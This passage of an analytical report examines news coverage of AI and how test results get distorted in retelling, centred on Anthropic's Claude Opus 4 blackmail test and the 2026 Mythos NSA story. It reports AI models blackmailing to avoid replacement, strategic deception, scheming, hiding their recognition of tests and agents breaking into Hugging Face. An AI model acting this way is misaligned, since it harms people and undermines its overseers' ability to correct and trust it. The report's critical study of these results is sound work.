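The older evidence is narrower than 30 studies might suggest. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) also reviewed the literature and likewise found that most studies reported positive coverage, with a slight drift towards the negative. It also found that the New York Times was the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies. The coverage itself relied heavily on a few people. In one count of British and American news over 30 years, the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the space given to AI scholars. In another, of 3,098 articles over 11 years, one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200.

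The study of the three dailies covers the end of this period in the most detail. Vicsek and colleagues expected either hype or disappointment and found mild disappointment. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent, but these averages combine figures that differ widely.

| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |
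| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoting only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting them and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting nobody invested in it | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The Journal supplied nearly half of the sample. Of the other 108 articles, 46 percent stressed costs and 34 percent stressed benefits, so the finding that coverage leaned positive depends on one business newspaper.

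"Invested" sources here include university researchers describing systems they had built, as well as company staff. Articles that quoted only invested sources were about six times as likely to stress benefits as articles that quoted none. Sources surely set the tone sometimes, but reporters also choose sources to fit the story. A reporter profiling a start-up will call its founder, whereas one writing about a wrongful arrest may have nobody on the developer's side to quote. The type of story could therefore determine both the sources and the tone, which would produce the same figures. Reporters could also supply the criticism themselves. At the New York Times, 38 percent of articles that quoted only invested sources still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at the Journal.

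Most articles contained no grand promises, and statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. Superlatives usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. The most frequent complaint, in 53 percent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About 9 percent mentioned unforeseen risks or a "run-away train". Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. "Superintelligence" rarely appeared, and reporters who used the word tended to criticise it.

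The articles studied were all published at least five months before ChatGPT's release, in a year when AI coverage had dipped, so the study is not evidence that newspapers are restrained about AI now. Vicsek and colleagues say that later coverage appears to have amplified stories of catastrophe.

### The year ChatGPT arrived

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 heavily read free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Part of the rise may be due to their use of Google to find the articles, since it may favour recent pages.

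Their software looked for semantic frames, a concept from linguistics that differs from Entman's frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word evokes. For example, "warned" evokes a warning, with a speaker and a topic. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but the later articles also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8) and so had more chances to include a danger word. The share of danger frames among all frames is a better measure because it does not depend on an article's length. It rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, or by about a quarter, and the share of warnings tripled.

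Two people then read 400 sentences that contained danger frames, half from each period. In the sentences from before the release, one reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent and the other in 31 percent. In the later sentences, the figures were 64 and 67.5 percent. The earlier sentences had often presented AI as neutral or even as the remedy, as when a reporter describes software that detects fraud. The new dangers were mostly specific misuses such as scams and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about a broad or unnamed threat from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. The two readers agreed on more than 75 percent of sentences. This is raw agreement, which is weaker evidence of reliability than an alpha of the same size, but the shift is large enough to hold even with considerable disagreement.

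Unexpectedly, sentences in which AI itself thinks, knows or speaks became less common, falling from 3.2 to 2.3 percent of the total. This doesn't show that reporters stopped humanising chatbots, because the measure counted only sentences with the word "AI" as the thinker or speaker. "ChatGPT told me it was lonely" would not count. In a separate analysis, ChatGPT's most common roles mostly involved communication.

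Other counts of the same months differ on the balance between positive and negative coverage. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they alternated between promises to solve social problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". In a preprint from the same year, Karanouh concluded that coverage of ChatGPT was still mostly positive.

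In Spain, the number of texts mentioning AI quadrupled from 98 in December 2022 to 411 in November 2023. García-Orosa and colleagues searched them for the word "risk", discarded uses such as "venture capital" (which contains the word in Spanish) and sorted the remaining statements by who or what was in danger. November 2023 had the most risk statements, with 100, of which 42 concerned civilisation and humanity. Governments met that month at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. April had 80 risk statements, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development.

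The team also connected the 31 statements about civilisation in May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the Center's statement appeared on May 30, so most of the month's coverage must have had another cause. Still, existential risk generally entered the news when people signed statements or held meetings, and it got little coverage in the summer, as Galtung and Ruge would have predicted.

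### How much of the coverage concerns existential risk

In the Spanish count, risks to civilisation and humanity were the largest category, at 152 of 547 statements (27.7 percent). In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 7.24 percent of articles, compared with 50.6 percent for societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent for legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They concluded that the press had not given in to talk of doomsday. García-Orosa and colleagues, however, saw a catastrophic narrative that might make readers disproportionately negative.

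Most of the gap comes from using different denominators. Allaham and colleagues gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they classified 32,439 of them as describing some effect of AI, good or bad, and 16,312 of those as describing at least one negative effect. The 7.24 percent is a share of the 16,312, or about 1,180 articles. Those 1,180 are about 3.6 percent of the articles that describe any effect and 2.8 percent of the full collection.

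| Compared with | Articles | Share on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting a negative effect of AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| Articles reporting any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| All AI articles collected | 42,853 | 2.8% |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures which dangers reporters stress when they write about danger, and the last measures how often readers of AI news encounter the idea of existential risk. People who read news in general encounter it much less often. If AI made up 2 percent of everything these outlets published, about one in 1,800 articles would mention existential risk.

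The Spanish 27.7 percent has an even smaller denominator, since it is a share of statements that contain the word "risk" and name what is at risk. The 152 statements could come from at most 5.6 percent of all 2,705 texts, and from fewer if some texts contained several. Using the widest denominator, Spain's figure is at most twice the 27-country figure, while the published percentages suggest it is almost four times as high. The Spanish category is also broader, since it includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns that could destabilise countries, so some of the 152 statements are not about extinction. But the search for "risk" missed statements that called AI a threat or a danger instead.

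The choice of denominator also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a newspaper runs 50 AI articles in one year, five of them on existential risk, and 800 two years later, 40 of them on existential risk. Coverage of existential risk has grown eightfold, but its share of AI coverage has halved, from 10 percent to 5. Critics who find the coverage alarmist can cite the growth, while those who think the risk is neglected can cite the falling share. For agenda-setting, the amount of coverage matters more than the share, because readers notice the 40 articles whether or not the paper also ran 760 others.

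Articles on AI safety that don't mention extinction are harder to count. The six-country study used categories from a repository of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". In the United States, 20 percent of articles that reported a harm fell into that category. This is nearly three times the existential-risk share in the 27-country study, although the same researchers drew both samples from the same news database for the same months. The category covers chatbots with flimsy guardrails as well as machines that escape human control. It would include a story about a model that cheated in a test, but also many about software that works badly.

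Most counts of newer coverage measure other things. Carma, a media-monitoring company, evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets. According to its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, OpenAI received 22 percent of coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not won it substantially better press than its rivals. This is some evidence against the idea that warnings are efficient advertising, at least for Anthropic in 2025. The 2026 edition, *Perceptions of AI*, covers 6,006 articles from January to June, with special attention to military uses, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives.

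Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, came closer to the subject. They ran topic models, software that groups texts by the words they share and the contexts of those words, on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals about the results. The main arguments included whether to slow down or speed up AI development, how AI systems come about, and whether they are tools or something like minds. But the team wanted to build a theory of how people make sense of AI, and did not set out to measure each argument's share of the news. Andrea Horvathova, in a thesis for the London School of Economics, studied only existential risk, and did a close reading of selected British articles rather than a count.

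The published figures for existential risk's share of coverage therefore extend to October 2024 at the latest. By September 2026, extinction had "entered the mainstream conversation", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so the 2.8 percent in the table is probably too low for that autumn and could easily be several times too low.

### Countries and political leanings

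Societal risks were the most common and legal risks the second most common in all six regions that Allaham and colleagues compared. Existential risks appeared in 9 percent of European and Middle Eastern articles that reported a harm, and in 6.7 percent of North American ones. Africa had the lowest share. All the articles were in English, so the European figure excludes the press that most Europeans read.

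The six-country study, which covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, shows larger contrasts. South African outlets gave the most attention to socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 44.6 percent of articles reporting a harm, and Israeli outlets the least, at 25.1 percent. The share for misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. Allaham and colleagues suggest that local history matters, and that debates after apartheid, for example, may explain South Africa's interest in discrimination by AI, but they did not test this.

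Nearly all these differences were statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests treat every article as an independent observation. Of the study's 105 outlets, 69 were American, leaving about seven for each of the other five countries. With so few outlets, one Israeli columnist who writes about deepfakes every week could make Israeli coverage as a whole seem focused on them. A fairer test would count each outlet, not each article, as one observation.

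The tone of coverage also varies by country. Weili Wang and co-authors, whose work Nielsen summarises, compared British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022 and found that each country's coverage of AI reflected national priorities and fears. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a cautionary bias in North American news narratives compared with those of other countries.

The older expectation was that the political right likes AI more than the left does. Brennen's team found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A 2024 study by Yi and co-authors found left-leaning outlets more critical, which fits the gap between the Journal and the Post. The 27-country study seems to show the reverse for existential risk, which appeared in 9.1 percent of articles reporting harms from right-wing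 outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-wing outlets.

The two findings are compatible, because Allaham and colleagues took their percentages only from articles that reported a harm. A right-wing site could publish mostly positive articles about AI and still discuss extinction in a larger share of its few negative ones. Some of the figures also rest on very few articles. Right-wing outlets in Oceania appear to be the most worried, with existential risk in 23.1 percent of their articles and societal risk in 61.5 percent. These percentages match three and eight articles out of 13.

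There is more evidence for the United States, covering 7,893 articles from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated from left to right. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1 percent of the roughly 460 articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 24.9 percent of articles from left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets complained that AI discriminated against conservatives, for instance when Google's Gemini portrayed the American founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

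Stories about safety divided in a similar way. In the "safety, failures, and limitations" category, left-wing outlets tended to write about AI that was not good enough, such as a chatbot without "a real moral compass". Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might be too capable and could annihilate humankind. The researchers picked out these examples, so they illustrate a difference in framing but don't measure it. If the difference is real, a count of "safety coverage" would show American outlets on both sides covering the same issue, even though their readers were learning about opposite problems.

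### Promotion, alarm or neither

Nielsen argues that coverage is mostly industry-led and too willing to accept companies' claims, while the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that it has become a panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she calls the reaction to AI far more extreme than the earlier backlash against social media. According to Nielsen, she objects that emphasising extinction diverts attention from present harms such as discrimination. Computer scientists in industry have complained to Nielsen about relentlessly negative stories about killer robots.

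One difference is the period covered. Most of the 30 studies in the Brause review draw on articles from before ChatGPT, when AI news was largely product news, while Weiss-Blatt's "AI panic" refers to coverage after it. Both could be accurate about their own years, and if so, a jump like the one Ryazanov and colleagues recorded between late 2022 and mid-2023 would be expected.

The choice of outlets matters at least as much. Vicsek and colleagues would have found mostly positive coverage if they had sampled only the Journal, and mostly negative coverage with only the Post. Automated collection misses articles behind paywalls. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified in the 27-country study, so they probably missed much of the detailed reporting by specialist desks. The results also depend on the subject. Constructive Institute's *AI in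 Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), a hand count of 498 articles on how Danish companies use AI, found that 47 percent were positive and 32 percent neutral. A company that adopts a tool usually has a success to announce, so this kind of coverage is likely to be positive even in a country whose editorial pages are gloomy about AI.

Headlines and full texts can also give different results for the same article. Roe and Perkins coded only headlines. Editors write headlines to attract readers, and caveats rarely fit in them. Someone who saw only Transformer's headline on Claude Mythos would code the article as alarm, while someone who read the more careful text might call it balanced. A count of headlines would also miss the grand promises in the three dailies, which took up a sentence or two deep in the text.

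The hardest disagreement to resolve is over what counts as "hype". Vicsek and colleagues follow the usual definition of inflated expectations combined with rising attention, but they count only hopeful expectations, so even an inflated prediction of catastrophe does not qualify. They note that other scholars use "doomsday hype" for exceptionally high expectations of AI's growth combined with an emphasis on disaster, and they recommend including it in future work. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats hype as a system built into journalism's norms, its labour politics and the language of the technology industry. *Technological hype and AI in journalism*, by Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, describes it as a force that organises attention and resources. If hype is such a system, a sceptical article can be part of it simply by adding to the attention, and counting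 superlatives could not show that hype was absent.

Different studies would classify an article with the invented headline "AI laboratory's chief warns of risk to humanity" in different ways. Brennen's team would presumably have counted it as industry-led, because it follows a statement by a company. Vicsek's coders would have recorded a cost and no hype, Ryazanov's software would have classified it as a warning, and the Spanish researchers would have recorded a risk to civilisation from a business source. Nielsen could cite the article as evidence that companies lead the news, and Weiss-Blatt could cite it as evidence of panic. Both would be right, since some of the most alarming warnings come from the companies. García-Orosa and colleagues found Spanish articles that made this point, quoting critics who suspected that executives talk about distant extinction to draw legislators' attention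 away from present harms.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They found fascination with ChatGPT but also persistent doubt about where AI was heading, according to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*. They argue that the coverage was neither simply hype nor free of it, and describe it as a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists become actors in the story they report. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also shared an assumption of "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain.

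Magalhães argues that journalists have served Big Tech's interests by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. This argument explains how a newspaper can criticize nearly every AI company and still help the industry. It is an interpretation of how journalists write, and Magalhães gives no percentages to compare with those in the other studies. A defender of the newspapers could answer that reporters have to describe what is likely, and that a halt to AI was unlikely in 2023.

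Activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles from the American dailies. In the Spanish outlets, nongovernmental organisations accounted for 3.8 percent of the voices on AI risk, compared with 25.6 percent for government and regulators and 21.5 percent for business.

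## How test results change as they are retold

Comparing articles with their sources can show whether reporters described a danger correctly, which counting articles cannot. Two stories about Anthropic's models differ in whether the public could make that comparison. In 2025 the press reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail, and Anthropic had published its own account of the test. In 2026 a story spread that a later model, Mythos, had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The story came from a secret exercise, and the public had only a senator's account of what a general had told him.

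### What the blackmail test measured

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 and described the blackmail test in three short paragraphs on page 28. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. The testers also used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

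In 84 percent of rollouts (complete runs of the scenario), Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even though the emails described a more capable replacement that shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied a replacement with different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that case. Earlier Claude models had also chosen blackmail in "a noticeable fraction of episodes".

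The last paragraph explains how the testers got this result. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers built a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

The 84 percent figure covers only runs in which nothing milder could save the model, so it doesn't show how often a customer's copy would face such a choice. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic wrote that extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk. This is consistent with the 84 percent figure because the situation being tested is rare. A sceptic could still object that Anthropic was judging its own product, and that plenty of customers will give an AI agent access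 to embarrassing emails.

### What the headlines kept

Headlines had little room for the detail in the system card. Four examples are Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, and the headlines in PC Gamer and The Decoder, a news site about AI.

| Outlet | Claim in the headline | What the system card reports |
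|---|---|---|
| Axios | The model has an "ability" to deceive and blackmail | How often the model chose blackmail when it had two options |
| Ynetnews | It tried to blackmail "its creators" | Threats against an invented engineer at an invented company |
| The Decoder | It blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced | The same invented engineer |
| PC Gamer | It will resort to blackmail in 84 percent of rollouts | 84 percent in one version of one scenario |
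| PC Gamer | It engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model | A finding about an early version of the model |

Ynetnews' headline is the furthest from the source, since a reader would reasonably conclude that Anthropic's own staff had received threats. The article itself mentioned the fictional company, and The Decoder's article described the threats as simulated, so these errors mainly misled people who read only the headlines. The word "ability" in the Axios headline is a subtler error. Any model that writes fluent English is able to write a threat, and the news was how often this one chose to.

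PC Gamer's second claim came from Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to examine an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied and advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic reduced before release. But Anthropic never ran Apollo's tests on the finished model, so nobody had shown whether the headline was true of the released model.

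Another error concerned the reason for Claude Opus 4's safety rating. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Axios explained that the rating was largely about the risk that the model could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons. The Decoder also explained this, but its opening sentence reported that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical "after" tests revealed escape attempts and blackmail. Someone who stopped there would think the blackmail had caused the rating.

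Retelling can also make a finding sound weaker. Axios reported in the text of its article that the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions", which understates the 84 percent rate. Fortune (2025) did better in a news story that opened with the word "often" and included both the fictional setting and the model's two options.

The programmer Simon Willison, who comments on AI releases on his weblog, quoted the passage from the card verbatim but stopped at the 84 percent figure, just before the paragraph on the two options. Even a verbatim quotation can leave out a source's qualifications, which often come in the next paragraph.

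The explainer *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* went to the other extreme and made the staging of the tests its main point. It described outputs that "simulated" blackmail and emphasised that a language model is software following mathematical operations, which needs no consciousness to produce them. This is a useful correction to headlines about treachery but a poor reason for calm, because a threatening email from a model with access to a real mailbox would do the same damage whether or not the model was conscious.

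Other test results had changed in retelling before Anthropic's did. After Apollo published tests of OpenAI's o1 model, posts claimed that researchers had caught ChatGPT lying to avoid being shut down. The fact-checking site Snopes traced the posts to Apollo's work, in which five of six models "showed scheming capabilities" in tasks built to reward scheming.

### Later tests, and new ways to misreport them

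Anthropic published a fuller study the next month. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, noted that the researchers tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) again included a caveat, noting that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives", so a model might find another way out. Claude Opus 4's highest rate in these scenarios was 96 percent. The earlier 84 percent came from a different test, so the higher number doesn't mean the model had become worse.

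By 2026 the finding had changed. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traced the original behaviour to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat, but in the blackmail scenario the model acted as an agent with tools. It therefore fell back on what it had learned from the text used in its first stage of training, and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers thought the model had most likely learned how AIs behave from science fiction.

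Gadget Review's *Claude Learned Blackmail From Hollywood* presented that hypothesis as an established cause and changed the science fiction to films. Its key takeaways gave the blackmail rate as 96 percent, without the "up to" that appeared later in the article, and one subheading attributed the behaviour to ChatGPT, another company's product. The takeaways also credited training on positive fiction with eliminating blackmail. In the experiment that used such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The scores of zero came from released models, for which Anthropic had changed its training in several ways.

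The Next Web (2026) reported the numbers correctly but got the method wrong. Its article described a new dataset in which fictional AI characters face "the same kinds of cornering scenarios" and choose differently. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their stories were not about blackmail and warned against relying on near copies of the test.

The figures behind the warning are averages of three tests on Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a human user who has an ethical problem, worked just as well on the tests and better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models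 that Anthropic had trained on near copies, scored close to zero on blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than some later models.

A result of zero is also less reliable because the model may have recognised the test. Anthropic used the tool mentioned earlier, which translates a model's internal activity into words, to examine runs in which a later model refused to blackmail anyone. Some of the translations included phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had mentioned no such suspicion in its answer. The Decoder reported that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected signs that the model recognised the test in more than 5 percent of cases. In its headline, it described models as "faking their own reasoning traces", which adds an intention to deceive. Leaving out a suspicion is less serious than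 faking, and the tool's translations are interpretations that may be wrong.

By mid-2026, newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing in the test, so an accurate account would have been less alarming than the 2025 headlines. It would also have been less comforting than saying the behavior had been "eliminated", since Anthropic wrote that its audits could not yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

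### "Hacked the NSA"

The second story began on June 11, 2026, when Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and had done so in hours, not weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, and according to the small newsletter Virtual Uncle, he introduced the remark with "thank God it was Anthropic".

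Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, quoted the sentence accurately in an article on June 14. It attracted little notice for a week, until screenshots spread on social media. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, users dropped the context and rephrased the quotation as "NSA confirms a breach", although the NSA had confirmed nothing.

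Small changes of wording then altered the claim. Warner's "our classified systems" meant the government's, and he mentioned the NSA as the employer of the man who had told him. The headline of Mishra (2026), an item on the digest app Inshorts, was *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*. It made the NSA the victim and changed "almost all" to "all", though the item gave the full quotation correctly underneath. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, in International Business Times, had a subheading in which the "NSA warns" of the breach, above a sentence saying that no government agency had confirmed it.

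Joshi tried to stop this on June 21. "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think", he wrote on X, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. He added that leaving out caveats had been a mistake. International Business Times reported the reversal a day after its first article, in *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. But *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026), published on a security news site on June 22, still presented the break-in as fact in its headline.

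Corrections can be misreported too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reported on June 22 that Joshi had called the viral version false, but it presented his inference about the test conditions as a finding, stating that testers had paired Mythos with other defensive tools in a simulated environment. It also dated the exercise to June 11, the day of Warner's remark, and suggested that the exercise explained why the government had restricted access to Anthropic's models on June 12. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a narrow way around the safeguards on a related model, Fable 5.

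No reporter added a new source until June 23, when an American official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, used the verb "found" and attributed the claim to an official. The reporters also cited a letter from more than 100 security experts and executives, who called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and using software flaws but "not uniquely good".

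Later articles did not all keep the distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) repeated it in the second paragraph. The same day, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) went back to "hacked", although its opening paragraph described vulnerabilities that the NSA had discovered in tests. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* called Warner "another witness" who had testified that Mythos could break into protected systems, but he had witnessed only a conversation with a general.

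A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, later quoted an update from The Economist in which an American official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, Rudd did say "hours, not weeks", but about a red-team exercise, in which an organisation's own testers play the attacker. If that is right, the central error was already in Warner's remark, and journalists who quoted him accurately repeated it. Joshi could have caught it by asking what "broke into" meant, but the answer may have been classified.

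It is still unclear whether Mythos got into any systems. The official who spoke to the Associated Press denied only that finding the flaws within hours meant exploiting them just as quickly. Security practitioners doubted that the model did much by itself. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Adrian Sanabria said all the evidence he had seen suggested it needed an expert to direct it.

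Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often don't go viral and may never reach the people who believed the first version. That is plausible, but she was speaking generally, and nobody seems to have counted the readers of either version of the Mythos story.

### How often summaries distort

These two stories are well known partly because they went wrong, so they don't show how often reports distort their sources. Three larger studies give a better idea, though none is about AI safety news.

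*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers they announced and with 668 news stories. Coders looked for three changes: advice more direct than the paper's, a correlation presented as a cause, and a conclusion about humans drawn from research on animals.

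| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters therefore seem to have taken most of the exaggeration from the universities' press releases. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a scientist who exaggerates in a press release may well exaggerate to a reporter too. Exaggerated releases did not clearly win more coverage, so the universities had little to gain from them. In the blackmail case, the developer had published the caveats and the headlines left them out, which is the less common pattern in these figures.

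Language models now write many summaries, and they make a similar mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, such as "the drug reduces symptoms" where the text said "the drug reduced symptoms in this trial". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those by human experts. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem, and newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones.

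PC Gamer's headline turns a test result into a prediction by changing the tense, from "threatened blackmail in 84 percent of runs" to "will resort to blackmail in 84 percent of rollouts." An AI-written digest of a system card would run the same risk on every line. However, Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from early 2025 and earlier, which developers have since replaced several times, so the rates they found may not apply to the models that write digests now.

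The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attribution in 31 percent of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

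The raters worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for audiences. The BBC announced the study under a headline saying that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", but that figure included answers with missing links, which can still be true. The figure for accuracy problems alone was less than half that. As with the blackmail test, a reporter would have had to open the study to find this out.

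### Publicity or disclosure

Many people who distrust these stories suspect the companies more than the reporters. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" (Fortune, 2026). Altman was criticising a competitor, but critics who weren't competitors soon made the same charge against OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

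Johannes Klingebiel, who studies media in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that companies publicize a system as an almost living thing that acts by itself, which makes the product seem powerful and shifts the blame from the people who ran the experiment. Reporters on deadline then repeat the description, he said. His account is credible and resembles what Sumner and colleagues found about universities.

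This criticism fits the two stories here less well. The Claude 4 system card contained the caveats that the headlines lacked. The NSA claim came from a senator, and Anthropic declined to comment when the Associated Press asked about it. Straight Arrow still cited the Associated Press report as another example of AI companies claiming that their products had carried out big hacks. The criticism applies better to the design of the blackmail test. Anthropic chose an extramarital affair as the secret, though a false expense claim would have given the model the same leverage and appealed far less to headline writers. Anthropic may have wanted a secret that was unmistakably serious, but it can hardly have been surprised by the coverage.

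The main argument for publishing test results is that outsiders can't judge a danger that a company keeps to itself. Goldman (2025) made this case in Fortune the week after Claude Opus 4 was released, in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that the people who need such information are a small minority who track the technology to keep it from causing major unintended harm. Headlines hardly matter to these readers because they read the system card itself.

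Anthropic also faced a backlash over another result it disclosed in the same card, in which the model reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Some critics warned that customers would stop trusting the model and the company. Goldman worried that other developers would learn to publish less, and some were already doing so. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card a month earlier, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, in a version that one expert called "meager". Companies can avoid headlines about alarming tests by not publishing them, so the coverage in effect punished the more open developer.

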